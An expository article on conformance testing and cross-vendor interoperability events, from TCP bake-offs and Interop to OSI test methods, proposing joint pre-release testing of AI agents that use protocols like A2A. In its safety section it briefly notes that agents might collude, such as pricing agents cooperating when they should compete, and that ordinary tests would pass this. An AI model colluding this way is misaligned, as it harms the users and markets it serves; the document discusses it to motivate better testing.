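# Conformance testing and cross-vendor interoperability events as a model for AI agents

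## What conformance tests and interoperability tests are

Conformance tests and interoperability tests are two ways to find out whether products from different makers will work together. A conformance test checks one product against a written standard. An interoperability test connects products from two or more makers and checks that they work together. Makers of phones, wireless devices, hospital software and web browsers rely on one or both. AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps for a user or an organisation. They have started to exchange work with agents from other companies, which raises the question of whether the same kind of testing could work for them.

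### Two programs and one file

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, because two programs on the ground used different units for the same number. One program calculated how hard the spacecraft's thrusters had pushed at each firing and wrote the result to a file, which the other used to estimate the spacecraft's path. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the first program wrote the numbers in pound-force seconds, but the second read them as newton-seconds and so underestimated every firing by a factor of 4.45. Each error was small, but the errors added up over the nine-month flight, as the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars, but the orbiter probably came within 57 km, and it could not survive below 80 km.

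For the first four months of the flight the file also had format errors, so the navigators could not use it and worked from emails instead. Engineers had fixed the format by April 1999, and the file then loaded properly, but its numbers were still wrong. Within a week the navigators could see that something was wrong, but nobody traced it to the units until after the loss.

The project's specification for this file required newton-seconds. A conformance test would have fed the thruster program a known firing and compared the output with the value the specification called for. An interoperability test would have run both programs end to end and compared the resulting path with a known answer. Either test would probably have exposed the mistake. NASA's investigators found that the software team had not properly used the specification in testing, and that end-to-end testing did not appear to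 have happened.

### One product on the bench, or two

In a conformance test, a laboratory connects a single product to a dedicated tester, a machine or program that simulates the other side of the connection. *Generic approach to interoperability testing* (2010), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, explains that the tester controls everything it sends and records everything that comes back. Engineers can therefore deliberately send malformed or out-of-order messages and see how the product responds.

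An interoperability test connects a product to another supplier's product instead of a tester. For example, engineers put two phones from different makers on the same network and call one from the other. They mostly see and hear what a user would. They cannot make either phone send a bad message on demand, so they learn little about how the phones handle errors.

Conformance testing is thorough but narrow, and a part that passes may still fail in a larger system, for instance because two makers read a vague sentence in the standard differently. Interoperability testing covers the whole system, but, as van der Veer and Wiles (2008) note in *Achieving Technical Interoperability*, two products can work together without either one following the standard, and their success doesn't guarantee that either will work with a third. Their rule of thumb is to concentrate on conformance for protocols and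 low-level infrastructure, and to shift towards interoperability testing for services, applications and entire systems. An AI agent is much more like an application than a radio protocol, so by this rule testing agents together should matter more than testing each one alone.

Different industries use much the same vocabulary. A *specification* is the written document that sets out how a protocol or product must behave, and an *implementation* is a program or device built to follow it. A *test suite* is a fixed collection of test cases, each with a stated rule for passing, and the *verdict* is the result of applying that rule. ETSI's *Interoperability Best Practices* recommends phrasing the rule as a question with only two possible answers, such as "Can speech from User B be heard and understood?" for a phone call. If the answer is no, the verdict applies to the whole arrangement, and somebody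 still has to find out whether the fault lies in one of the phones or in the network between them.

*What is this thing called Conformance?*, a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes conformance testing as a search for errors, in which a failed test proves that the implementation departs from the specification, but passing every test only increases confidence that it conforms. That confidence is greater when the tests are many and varied.

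*Certification* is a formal statement that a product has passed the required tests, and it usually brings a logo or access to a market. A *plugfest* is an event where several vendors test their products, often unfinished, with each other. Engineers also call these events bake-offs. ETSI calls its own Plugtests, and had organised more than 150 by the time of its best-practices brochure. Plugfests reveal mistakes in the standard as well as in the products. They generally lack the structured, repeatable tests that a certificate needs, so ETSI treats certification as a separate activity. In its scheme, a new product is tested against "qualified equipment", meaning products that have already passed. If no product has qualified yet because the technology is new, the first few are tested against each other and all qualify together. A product that later changes in design or implementation loses its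 qualified status and has to pass again.

### Four levels of working together

Van der Veer and Wiles distinguish four levels of interoperability. Technical interoperability covers the hardware, software and protocols that let machines exchange messages. Syntactic interoperability concerns the format and encoding of those messages, and semantic interoperability concerns what their content means. Organisational interoperability is the ability of organisations to pass meaningful information to each other across different systems, regions and cultures. Other lists differ, and the European Commission's framework for public services, for example, has a legal level and no separate syntactic one. On ETSI's scale, the Mars file had a syntactic fault until April 1999 and a semantic fault throughout.

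Van der Veer and Wiles limit their advice to the technical and syntactic levels, and most certification covers only those levels too. A phone's certificate covers whether a call connects, but not whether the callers understand each other. That limit was sensible in 2008, because the two engineers described the semantic level as concerning how people interpret the content. AI agents do some of that interpreting themselves, so a misunderstanding can now be a fault in the product.

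Agent protocols, the specifications for messages between agents or between agents and tools, show both kinds of trouble. The best-known protocol for messages between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. Its version 1.0 made changes that broke every program written to read version 0.3, such as renaming the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A fixed test suite finds such faults easily. Problems are harder to detect in the list of skills that an A2A agent publishes about itself, because the list consists of names, tags and examples with no defined meaning. An agent might advertise "book travel", for example, but the protocol doesn't specify whether that includes paying for the ticket.

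The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and databases, has the same limit. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) says that MCP "standardizes interoperability rather than meaning". However, *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, credits A2A with a semantic layer that answers the question "do we understand what we mean?" Ghumare's account is more convincing on this point because it deals with what version 1.0 actually defines. Even if a protocol includes a semantic layer, agents may still have to guess what goes in it.

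### How many tests

Conformance testing N products takes N runs of the test suite. The number of pairings to test for interoperability grows much faster, because each product has N−1 possible partners. This gives N(N−1) pairings if A with B and B with A count separately, or N(N−1)/2 if the order makes no difference.

| Products | Conformance runs, N | Pairings, N(N−1)/2 | Pairings where it matters who starts, N(N−1) |
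|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 380 |

The right-hand column is probably the relevant one for agents. In A2A, one agent hands over a task and the other carries it out, and an agent that gives clear instructions may be poor at following them. Each entry in the table stands for a whole test suite.

Updates multiply the work again if a changed product has to requalify. Suppose 20 developers each release four new versions a year, and every new version has to be tested with the other 19 products. That makes 1,520 pairings a year, or 3,040 tests if each side of a pair starts once, compared with 80 conformance runs.

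A shared protocol reduces the number of adapters developers must write, but not the number of combinations to test. Without one, 20 applications that each want to use 20 tools may need 400 separate adapters. With one, as *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* points out for MCP, the work grows with the sum of the two numbers, here 40. All 400 combinations can still fail, and certification schemes usually test only a sample of them. ETSI's guide does not require a new product to be tested against every qualified one, but it notes that testing with more partners makes the product more likely to work with the rest of the market.

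### Why agents from different developers now meet

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often to achieve a specified goal. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that gives it tools, memory and a way to communicate. Unlike older automation, they do not follow a fixed plan, so they can handle more variety but are also harder to predict.

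One company may run several agents, say one that processes new employees and another that opens their computer accounts. Agents from separate developers used to have little contact, because each new pairing needed custom code to hand over work. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a "card" listing its abilities and contact details, which another agent can read before delegating a task to it. In August, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) announced that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. The announcement also reported more than 150 organisations backing the protocol and live use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. But backing a standard takes less effort than using it, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) found in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. Agents from different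 developers do interact, then, but probably less often than the list of backers suggests.

### The proposal and the safety case for it

The proposal is to test such agents together before release. A neutral host, meaning an organisation that runs tests among competitors and controls who sees the results, would connect each new agent to other developers' agents that are already in use. The pairs would work through realistic tasks, with each side starting in turn, and the host would report failures to the developers concerned while they could still fix them. Even a very careful developer cannot find these faults alone, because the other agent in the failing pair belongs to someone else. Van der Veer and Wiles also make an argument from cost for telecoms. Companies can share a fairly cheap fix during development, or each can pay for an expensive one later in full view of the market. ETSI's members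 said they preferred the shared fix.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the safety argument for testing agents together in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They argue that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation" although those systems will soon interact, and that good results for each system alone do not show how a group will behave. Reid and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents controlled by a single organisation. They leave agents with separate owners to future work and expect coordination between them to be harder.

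The closest match to an interoperability failure is what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, in which agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. They demonstrated it by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate vision model described each road scene to both. Models without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The experiment is small and the researchers built in the incompatibility, so the figures don't indicate how often agents on the market would clash. They do show that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sensible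 rule. A test of the pair would reveal the clash but not which agent was wrong, since each correctly followed the convention it was trained on.

Joint testing fits other parts of the safety case less well. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas conflict between agents with different goals could get worse. Pass/fail criteria are hard to write for conflict, because a hard bargain may be good for one user and bad for the other. An ordinary interoperability test would also record a pass when agents collude, that is, cooperate when they should compete, as two pricing agents might. To work as a safety measure, joint testing would also need test cases that look for unwanted cooperation, which the older industries have had little reason to write.

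Developers may not organise the tests themselves. Hammond and colleagues see many of these risks as collective action problems, which private companies tend to neglect, and they name commercial secrecy as a barrier to joint testing. They suggest that governments could help bring developers together, for instance through AI safety institutes.

Other industries have faced the same reluctance between rivals and dealt with it in different ways. Four questions bring out the differences, and the answers decide how much of each scheme could carry over to agents:

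1. What do the testers test? It may be a finished product, a prototype, or only the part that handles messages.
2. What do they test it against? The candidates are a written specification, a reference product, and whatever rivals happen to bring.
3. Who runs the tests, and who sees the results? A vendor will bring unfinished work to a room where its failures stay private, and may well refuse if they go on a public list.
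4. What makes vendors take part? A law can do it, and so can a logo that customers look for or a large buyer that turns away products without a certificate. Sometimes the chance to find bugs early is enough.

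## 1978 to 2011: Internet engineers test programs against each other

The engineers who built the early Internet tested their programs against each other before they had a settled specification. The programs implemented two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries small packets of data, called datagrams, from one network to the next, and some get lost or damaged on the way. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end. It numbers the data, checks what arrives and resends missing pieces. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded the work, and several universities and contractors each wrote a version for a different kind of computer.

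### Six programs that could only reach themselves

On 4 December 1978, engineers tried to connect their four TCP programs to one another at a Defense Department engineering centre in Reston, Virginia. The programs ran on machines ranging from a small LSI-11 at the research institute SRI to an IBM 360 mainframe at UCLA, according to Computer History Wiki's *TCP and IP bake offs*. Bob Braden, who wrote the UCLA program, remembered in *notable "bakeoffs"* (2014) that some of the programs were rather buggy. He assumed that everyone had first connected their program to itself, which TCP allows, but he knew that a program could pass that test and still fail with others.

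The next test supported his claim. Jon Postel, who edited the protocol documents, organised it on 27 and 28 January 1979 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and the engineers called it a bake-off. The engineers, who had written six programs between them, took empty offices along one corridor, logged in to their own computers over the ARPANET (the Internet's predecessor) and shouted to each other through the doors. Jack Haverty (2024), who took part, recalled in *early networking* that each program could connect to itself, but none could connect to any other.

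The problem was the checksum. A TCP sender adds up the contents of each segment, TCP's unit of data, by a fixed rule and attaches the total. The receiver repeats the sum and discards the segment if the totals differ. Haverty (2006) explained in *TCP/IP Meeting dates* that the programs included different fields in the sum and used different byte orders, so each one rejected everything the others sent. The engineers all agreed to switch the check off, got the basic connections working, and corrected the checksums. They then switched the check back on and ran every test again. By the end, all six programs could exchange data. Postel then worked out what the programs were computing and revised the specification to match.

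In 2024 Haverty blamed the programmers for failing to turn a simple specification into code. But Haverty (2014), in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 4*, had attributed most of that weekend's problems to ambiguities in the text. The earlier explanation is easier to believe, since six programmers had read the same document and none of their versions matched. A conformance test would have been little help, because its author would have had to rely on the same ambiguous text.

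Internet engineers publish their specifications in a series of documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). RFC 1025, *TCP and IP bake off* (Postel, 1987), explains that in the early days the only way to show that a program was correct was to run it against the others and argue that the results proved it right. Postel wrote that these arguments were as likely to change the specification as the program.

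The engineers had good reason to take part. Haverty remembers strong pressure to finish the specification, which later became a Defense Department standard, and the bake-off was part of that work. The engineers were also researchers on a shared project and had no customers to lose if a program failed.

### Points for crashing an opponent

Postel ran another bake-off over the network in April 1980, with the engineers working from their own sites. The rules, which he reprinted in *TCP Testing* (Postel, 1985), gave them until 27 April to test and until midnight on 28 April to report their own scores on an "honor system". But for most points, an engineer at the other end of the connection could have contradicted a false claim.

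Postel named the divisions after boxing weights. In the Featherweight Division, a program connected to itself. It earned one point each for opening a connection, sending and receiving data, and closing the connection without crashing. Repeating all three steps without a restart earned two points, and a complete conversation through a testing gateway earned five, for a total of 10. In the Middleweight Division, a program went through the same five steps with somebody else's program for double the points, so each partner was worth 20.

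If six programs entered, as in January 1979, each would have five partners and could earn 5 × 20 = 100 points in the Middleweight Division, ten times what it could earn alone. Postel changed the scoring between 1979 and 1980, so this example combines the 1979 number of entrants with the 1980 rules, but it shows how heavily the rules favoured connecting to other people's programs. Each program scored for the connections it opened itself, so a full round among N programs had N(N−1) pairings, or 30 for six programs.

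Half the points in both divisions depended on the testing gateway. A gateway is a computer that passes datagrams between networks, and RFC 1025 suggests using a deliberately unreliable one, which Postel called a "flakeway". An engineer could set the percentage of datagrams that the gateway dropped, corrupted or delivered out of order, and change these settings while it ran. TCP's main job is to recover from such faults, but two programs might never have had to do so on a clean connection.

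In the Heavyweight Division, a program earned 10 points for holding open connections to more than one other program at once, and 10 for coping when TCP's 32-bit counter reached its limit of about 4.3 billion and restarted from zero. It earned another 10 for processing a "Kamikaze" packet, a segment with as many features as possible turned on, including the signals to open and to close a connection.

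The Heavyweight rules also awarded points for breaking other engineers' programs. An engineer earned 30 points for crashing an opponent's program with segments that obeyed the specification, 20 for crashing it with illegal segments, and 10 for proving that its checksum test was faulty or disabled. Unlike the testers in an ordinary interoperability test, every engineer at a bake-off had brought a program they could rewrite on the spot, so they could send whatever bad messages they liked. The points gave them a reason to look for weaknesses that a rival program's author had missed.

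The best-known crash happened late in the 1979 event. Bill Plummer, who wrote a TCP for the PDP-10 computer, called down the corridor to ask Dave Clark, who wrote the version for the Multics operating system, to turn off his checksum test again. Clark did, Plummer sent a Kamikaze packet, and Multics crashed. Plummer claimed his points, and the engineers argued about whether such a trick should count. The 1980 rules gave no points to any program with the checksum test disabled.

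According to RFC 1025, the bake-offs ignored performance because it depends too much on conditions at the time. The TCP specification also left open congestion control, which is how a sender should slow down when the network is overloaded. Later in the 2014 discussion, Haverty wrote that nobody knew the right answer in 1980, and that programs could work together without agreeing on one as long as they shared the packet formats and the basic sequence of steps in a connection. He and his colleagues expected to replace TCP version 4 within about a year. They had chosen a simple checksum as a placeholder, to spare the slow computers of the time. But version 4 was very hard to change once it became a standard, and TCP still uses that checksum. Temporary choices in agent protocols may last just as long once many companies have tested their products against them.

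### Competitors join in

In the mid-1980s companies began to use the same method for products they sold. Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, had developed the Network File System (NFS), which lets a computer use files stored on another machine as if they were its own. Sun licensed NFS to other companies. Sixteen vendors shared files across five operating systems on one network at a trade conference in February 1986, according to a paper by one of the NFS developers that *NFS at 40* quotes.

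Sun also held a yearly event, the Connectathon, where vendors tested their versions of NFS together. John Mashey of MIPS Computer Systems, a competing computer maker, credited the Connectathon with much of NFS's success in a message to other Unix engineers, *RFS vs. NFS* (Mashey, 1988). It let a vendor test against more machines than any but the biggest companies could own, and he thought it one of the best examples of cooperation between competitors he had seen.

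Vendors at the Connectathon used test programs as well as pairings. Sun Microsystems' *NFS Rev 2 Testsuite* (1990) had separate groups of programs for basic file operations, general use of a file system, and known trouble spots. Even so, an engineer quoted in *RFS* remembered having to change a program so that it worked with one vendor's product without breaking it for another. A former Sun employee in the same discussion complained that at other companies NFS only "sorta worked", so the Connectathon evidently did not bring every vendor up to Sun's standard.

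Sun hosted Connectathon and also competed with the vendors who attended. It had designed the protocol, wrote the test programs and owned the Connectathon name. The other vendors seem to have accepted this because they got a lot of testing in return. Companies now take turns hosting the successor event, the Bakeathon. Red Hat hosted the one in October 2024 near Boston, where eight companies tested more than eight implementations over a week, according to the IETF's *Update on the NFS Version 4 Working Group*. They also tried out new features, including test code for a draft extension on both Linux and FreeBSD. Oracle sponsored the next Bakeathon, held in Michigan in May 2025, which offered remote access to engineers who could not travel (*Announcing the Spring 2025 NFS Bake-a-thon*, Lever, 2025).

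The Interop trade show made interoperability testing public. Its founder, Dan Lynch, held an invitation-only workshop on TCP/IP in August 1986. By his account on the Interesting People mailing list, about 300 people from about 100 organisations attended. In September 1988 he turned the workshop into an exhibition with a working network that ran through the hall. Strom, in *The storied history of the Interop Shownet*, counts 51 exhibitors on that first network, and other sources give 50 or 54. Exhibitors had to connect to the network and, as one of the volunteers who built it put it in *Interop historical material*, "try to interoperate". The volunteer added that the volunteers were not kind to vendors who tried to stay separate.

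Customers could now watch products fail. In 1988 a bug in one TCP/IP command crashed the show network, and the show's Cisco routers turned out to have the same bug. Engineers had the network working again within minutes. In 1991 a fibre-optic network in the hall failed completely, and restarting a router did not fix it until someone also reset the router's network adapter. Steve Hultquist, who helped to run the show network, told Strom that Wellfleet, 3Com and Cisco were sending new router software during the show. After 1991 the organisers kept untested equipment on its own network, so that a fault there could not bring down everyone else's connection.

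No government required any of this. *behind the towers* (2023), a recollection from the vendors' side, says that taking part was voluntary but necessary for any company that hoped to sell in this market. Lynch recalled in *Interop as part of Internet History* (Auerbach, 2020) that his early advertising used the line "I know it works. I saw it at Interop". Buyers used to get everything from one large supplier, such as IBM, which they could blame when something broke. The show network gave them some assurance that products from different suppliers would work together.

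A good demonstration alone probably did not win the market for TCP/IP. In June 1988, backers of OSI, a rival family of protocols, staged their own event with 50 vendors. History of Computer Communications' *ENE and Interop* puts its attendance at 10,000 to 11,000, about twice that of Interop three months later. Brian Lloyd, who worked for a modem maker at the time, told Strom that OSI failed because its backers could not show products working together in the early 1990s. But Lloyd was on the winning side, and TCP/IP already had a working network with users.

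Interop ran into difficulties after the products had started to work. In 1999 the organisers split the show network into a reliable part for exhibitors and a laboratory for new technology. By then other conferences offered Internet access too, and leading vendors had less to gain. Larry Lang, who worked at Cisco, told Strom that Cisco saw little point in an expensive display that made all the products look equivalent once its main competitor was Wellfleet, another router maker, instead of IBM. The show survives in Tokyo, where it draws more than 120,000 visitors a year (The Internet Protocol Journal, 2025). Lang's remark suggests that smaller companies gain most from joint testing, because it helps them sell against a dominant supplier. If a few developers come to dominate the market for AI agents, they may also see little reason to take part.

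### Two independent implementations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, turned the bake-off habit into a written rule. Under RFC 2026, published in 1996, a specification moved through three levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Standard. It could reach Draft Standard only after its supporters submitted a report showing that at least two implementations "from different code bases" worked together. Moving from Draft Standard to Standard depended on widespread use.

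The implementations had to be independent because two copies of the same program share the same mistakes. In January 1979 every program worked perfectly with itself, including the checksum. If two companies had both built their products from one of those programs, the products would have connected, and nobody would have learned that the specification was too vague for a third company to follow. If two teams work separately from the specification alone and their programs connect, the specification is probably detailed enough. The web's standards body later abandoned Web SQL, a proposed database feature for browsers, because everyone who implemented it had used the same database program.

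Programs from different organizations may be only partly independent. By 1979, BBN, the contractor that had built the ARPANET, had adapted one of its two Unix versions from SRI's program. Two AI agents from separate companies may likewise run on the same language model, and a successful test between them would then be weaker evidence that either works with an agent built on a different model.

Few specifications reached the two-implementation test. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011) reported in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (RFC 6410) that the vast majority never left the Proposed level and that very few had advanced in the previous decade. The old process also called for a yearly review of stalled specifications, but the reviews had not taken place, and skipping them had done no visible harm. Vendors could build and sell products from a Proposed Standard, so they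 probably had little to gain from writing the report needed to advance it.

RFC 6410 merged the top two levels into one, called Internet Standard. A specification now needs at least two independent implementations that work together, with widespread deployment and successful use in operation. It must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement. If it depends on patents, at least two independent users must have obtained licences. The IETF no longer requires a formal interoperability report, because Housley and colleagues reasoned that deployment and use are enough to show that the implementations work together.

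That rule is sensible for a network protocol, where a failure is usually visible and an engineer can fix it with an update. It also means the proof comes from the public network, after release. For agents that can spend money or change records, waiting for that proof would give up the main benefit of testing them together, which is finding faults before anyone relies on the product.

The IETF still brings programmers together in person. Since 2015 it has run hackathons, usually on the weekend before its meetings, where teams write code for draft specifications and often connect it to other teams' code. They then tell the groups responsible for the drafts what was unclear or did not work. Taking part is voluntary, and a specification can become a standard without being tested at a hackathon. Developers of QUIC, a newer protocol that does much of TCP's work, ran early tests between their programs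 at these events and later automated the tests.

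## 1983 to 2008: Formal conformance testing, and why passing it is not enough

The backers of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols that later lost the market to TCP/IP, planned to finish each standard on paper and then test products against it. The bake-off engineers had worked in the opposite order. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) led the OSI work, and in 1983 they merged their drafts of the model that all the OSI protocols would follow.

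Vendors in many countries would build the products, so a buyer in one country had to be able to trust a test from a laboratory in another. ISO and ITU therefore agreed on a common method, which ISO published as ISO/IEC 9646 and ITU as Recommendation X.290, first issued in 1988. In a revised text, ITU (1995) said the aim was for buyers and laboratories to accept test results widely, so that vendors would not have to repeat the tests. ITU still lists that text as in force, and the method has outlived the protocols it was written for. In 2008 van der Veer and Wiles reported that nearly all of ETSI's conformance test suites followed it.

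### From a written standard to a verdict

A small invented standard makes the method easier to follow. It covers orders that a buying program sends to a selling program, and it has four rules:

1. An order must give an item and a quantity, and may give a delivery date.
2. The seller must confirm or refuse an order within 30 seconds.
3. The seller must refuse an order that lacks an item or a quantity.
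4. A buyer that has received no reply may send the order once more.

Alder is a buying program from one vendor, and Birch is a selling program from another.

Before any testing, each vendor fills in a questionnaire called a protocol implementation conformance statement, or PICS. It lists the standard's compulsory and optional features, and the vendor marks the ones its product supports. Alder's vendor answers that Alder never gives a delivery date but does resend orders. The laboratory compares the answers with the standard, so it can spot a missing compulsory feature before connecting the product. The vendor also fills in a second form with practical details, such as the product's network address.

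Test writers first write a *test purpose* for each requirement, a short description in ordinary prose of what to check, such as "check that the seller refuses an order with no quantity". They then turn it into a test case, which sets out the messages the tester sends, the possible replies, and the verdict for each reply. ISO and ITU recommended a notation for this, the Tree and Tabular Combined Notation (TTCN), in which a test case branches like a tree, with one branch for each possible reply. In the example, the tester sends an order with no quantity and starts a 30-second timer. The seller passes if it refuses the order, and fails if it confirms the order or doesn't reply before the timer runs out.

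Test cases at this stage do not depend on any particular equipment. The makers of test systems turn them into programs that run on their own machines. The tests can contain mistakes too, so ETSI tries them on real products where it can. Van der Veer and Wiles estimate that full validation adds up to 40% to the cost of writing the tests.

The laboratory then selects the test cases that match the vendor's answers. It tests whether Alder resends orders properly because the vendor claimed that feature, and it skips the tests for delivery dates. It may first run a few basic connection tests to see whether a full run is worthwhile. The laboratory logs every message so that others can check the verdicts later.

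The verdict is a *pass* if the product met the requirement in the test purpose and sent nothing invalid, and a *fail* if it broke the requirement or sent something invalid. The laboratory records *inconclusive* when the evidence supports neither verdict. Suppose a test is meant to check the contents of a confirmation, but Birch refuses the order because the item is out of stock. The standard allows a refusal, so Birch has not failed, but the tester has no confirmation to check.

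*Conformance Testing* (1993), a set of guidelines, told laboratories to report a test as "not run" if an error or ambiguity in the standard had spoiled it. This is fair to the vendor, but it removes tests from the parts of the standard that two vendors are most likely to read differently.

At the end, the laboratory writes a summary for its client and a detailed report listing the verdict on every test. The laboratory can be an independent company, a buyer, a telephone administration or a department of the vendor itself. ISO and ITU left testing voluntary and treated buyers' demands for it as outside their remit, so any pressure on vendors to take part had to come from customers or certification schemes.

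### A mathematical definition of conformance

Researchers also wanted a mathematical definition of conformance that software could use to generate tests. The best known is *ioco*, short for input/output conformance, which Tretmans developed at the University of Twente and presented in *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems* (1996). A product conforms if, after any sequence of events that the specification describes, it produces only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output, so a product that stays silent when the specification requires a reply does not conform.

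In symbols, an implementation *i* conforms to a specification *s* if, for every sequence σ that *s* describes,

out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*s* after σ)

Here "out" means the set of possible outputs, including silence, and ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one.

Tretmans (2018) illustrates inputs and outputs with a drinks machine specified to serve coffee for 10 cents and tea for 20, where coins are the inputs and drinks are the outputs. A machine that serves tea for 10 cents does not conform, nor does one that takes the 10 cents and does nothing. But a machine that also accepts 50 cents and pours soup does conform, because the specification covers only 10-cent and 20-cent coins.

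Now suppose the specification allows either tea or coffee for 20 cents. A machine that always serves tea and one that always serves coffee both conform, but a customer who wants tea can use only the first. Wherever a standard leaves a choice open, two vendors can choose differently and both pass the conformance tests.

Even a perfect definition of conformance does not make complete testing practical. Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, note that the usual ways of generating tests from such a definition may need an unbounded number of runs to be complete. Theorists have also proved that, under certain restrictions, parts that each fully conform to their specifications form a correct whole. But "correct" means that the whole does nothing its combined specifications rule out, so the proof does not rule out failures that the specifications allow.

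### Two products that pass every test

Alder and Birch now go to the laboratory. Alder resends an order if it gets no reply within 10 seconds. Birch takes 15 seconds to check the warehouse before it accepts an order.

| Product | What the tester does | What the product does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Waits for an order | Sends one with an item and a quantity | Pass |
| Alder | Confirms the order at once | Records the confirmation and sends nothing more | Pass |
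| Alder | Stays silent | Sends the order once more after 10 seconds, then stops | Pass |
| Birch | Sends a valid order | Confirms it after 15 seconds | Pass |
| Birch | Sends an order with no quantity | Refuses it after 2 seconds | Pass |

A shop then uses Alder to order 100 lamps from a warehouse that runs Birch. Alder gets no reply within 10 seconds, so it sends the order again. Birch confirms the first order at 15 seconds and the second at 25 seconds, and the warehouse ships 200 lamps.

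The fault is in the standard, so an extra test would not have caught it. The standard does not specify how long a buyer must wait, or require a number on each order that would let the seller recognise a repeat. If the tester had waited 15 seconds before replying, Alder would have resent the order after 10, as rule 4 allows, and still passed. A rule that buyers must wait 30 seconds would have prevented the double order.

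Van der Veer and Wiles classify such failures by the question one product might ask the other. The double order belongs under "Why did you do that?", which covers a product doing something the other side did not expect. The two authors usually attribute these failures to a standard that is ambiguous or leaves too much open, or to a badly designed interface.

"What did you say?" covers messages that arrive but are unclear. Suppose the standard never defines "quantity". Alder's programmers take quantity to mean single lamps, Birch's take it to mean boxes of ten, and an order for 100 lamps becomes an order for 1,000. Both products pass the conformance tests, because the tests check only that the order contains a number.

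"Where are you?" means that communication has broken down altogether. Van der Veer and Wiles give the example of a wireless headset that cannot talk to a laptop. Alder and Birch would have the same trouble if the standard let vendors choose between a text format and a binary one, and each supported a different one. Each product would still pass the tests for its own format. Users may also think the other side has gone if many products keep resending messages that nobody can read and slow the network too much.

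Different versions of the standard cause similar trouble. If version 2 made the delivery date compulsory, Alder could have a valid pass for version 1 and Birch for version 2, yet Birch would refuse every order from Alder.

Untested combinations are a different problem, because one of the products does break the standard. Birch might handle delivery dates and large orders correctly on their own but lose the date when an order has both. A standard with ten optional features has 1,024 combinations of them, and a suite that tests each feature on its own covers very few.

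ITU warns that conformance is necessary but not sufficient for products to work together. It recommends comparing the two vendors' questionnaires before connecting their products, which would reveal the different formats and versions. It also suggests comparing choices that the standard leaves open, such as the length of a timer. This could have exposed the double order if both vendors had written down their timings. Neither comparison would show that the vendors understood "quantity" differently, so ITU also recommends a trial connection.

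### What went wrong in practice

*Interoperability testing in an Implementation of ISO/OSI Protocols* (Castori, Pleinevaux and colleagues, 1995) describes a Swiss test campaign in which the team connected its own software to commercial products from vendors such as Siemens and DEC. The software, about 150,000 lines of code, implemented a set of OSI protocols for factories. For each product, the team opened a connection, exchanged data and closed the connection, with its software acting as both client and server where possible. The team found 23 problems, most of them while opening the connection.

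| Type of problem | Product broke a clear rule | Vendor made a permitted choice | Standard was unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Optional fields | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Addresses | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Error codes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Encoding of messages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing consistency check | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 5 | 23 |

A thorough conformance test might have caught the 14 breaches. Most of the mistakes over optional fields came from products that required an optional field or could not handle one. Any conformance test would probably have missed the other nine problems, 39% of the total, because no product had clearly broken a rule. In one case, the standard did not make clear whose capabilities a product should list when it accepted a connection. One vendor had used one reading for its list of services and the other for its list of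 capabilities.

The campaign was small, and some of the products had been through few or no interoperability tests before, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Castori and colleagues compared their results with tests that Hewlett-Packard had run on eight products in 1990. Those tests found 45 problems, 42 of them in the top three protocol layers, where many came from the encoding of messages. The encoding rules allowed two ways of writing a message's length, and several products had trouble reading both. By the time of the Swiss tests, vendors could use reliable encoding tools, and only one such problem remained. AI developers who use the same software library for A2A messages would probably avoid similar faults, though they would also share any mistakes in the library.

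Research on standards themselves points to similar causes. In *Difficulties implementing standards*, Egyedi and Dahanayake (2003) studied three cases: the OSI protocols, the document languages SGML and XML, and the software design language UML. They found errors, ambiguities, inconsistencies and parallel options in the standards, as well as products that departed from them. *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (Egyedi, 2007) drew on an analysis of the institutions involved, three case studies and a debate among experts. It concluded that many causes of incompatibility could be addressed, particularly in how committees develop standards, but that some dilemmas had no easy solution. It also found that problems with writing a standard could not usefully be separated from problems with implementing it. Case studies can identify causes, but they cannot show how common each one is.

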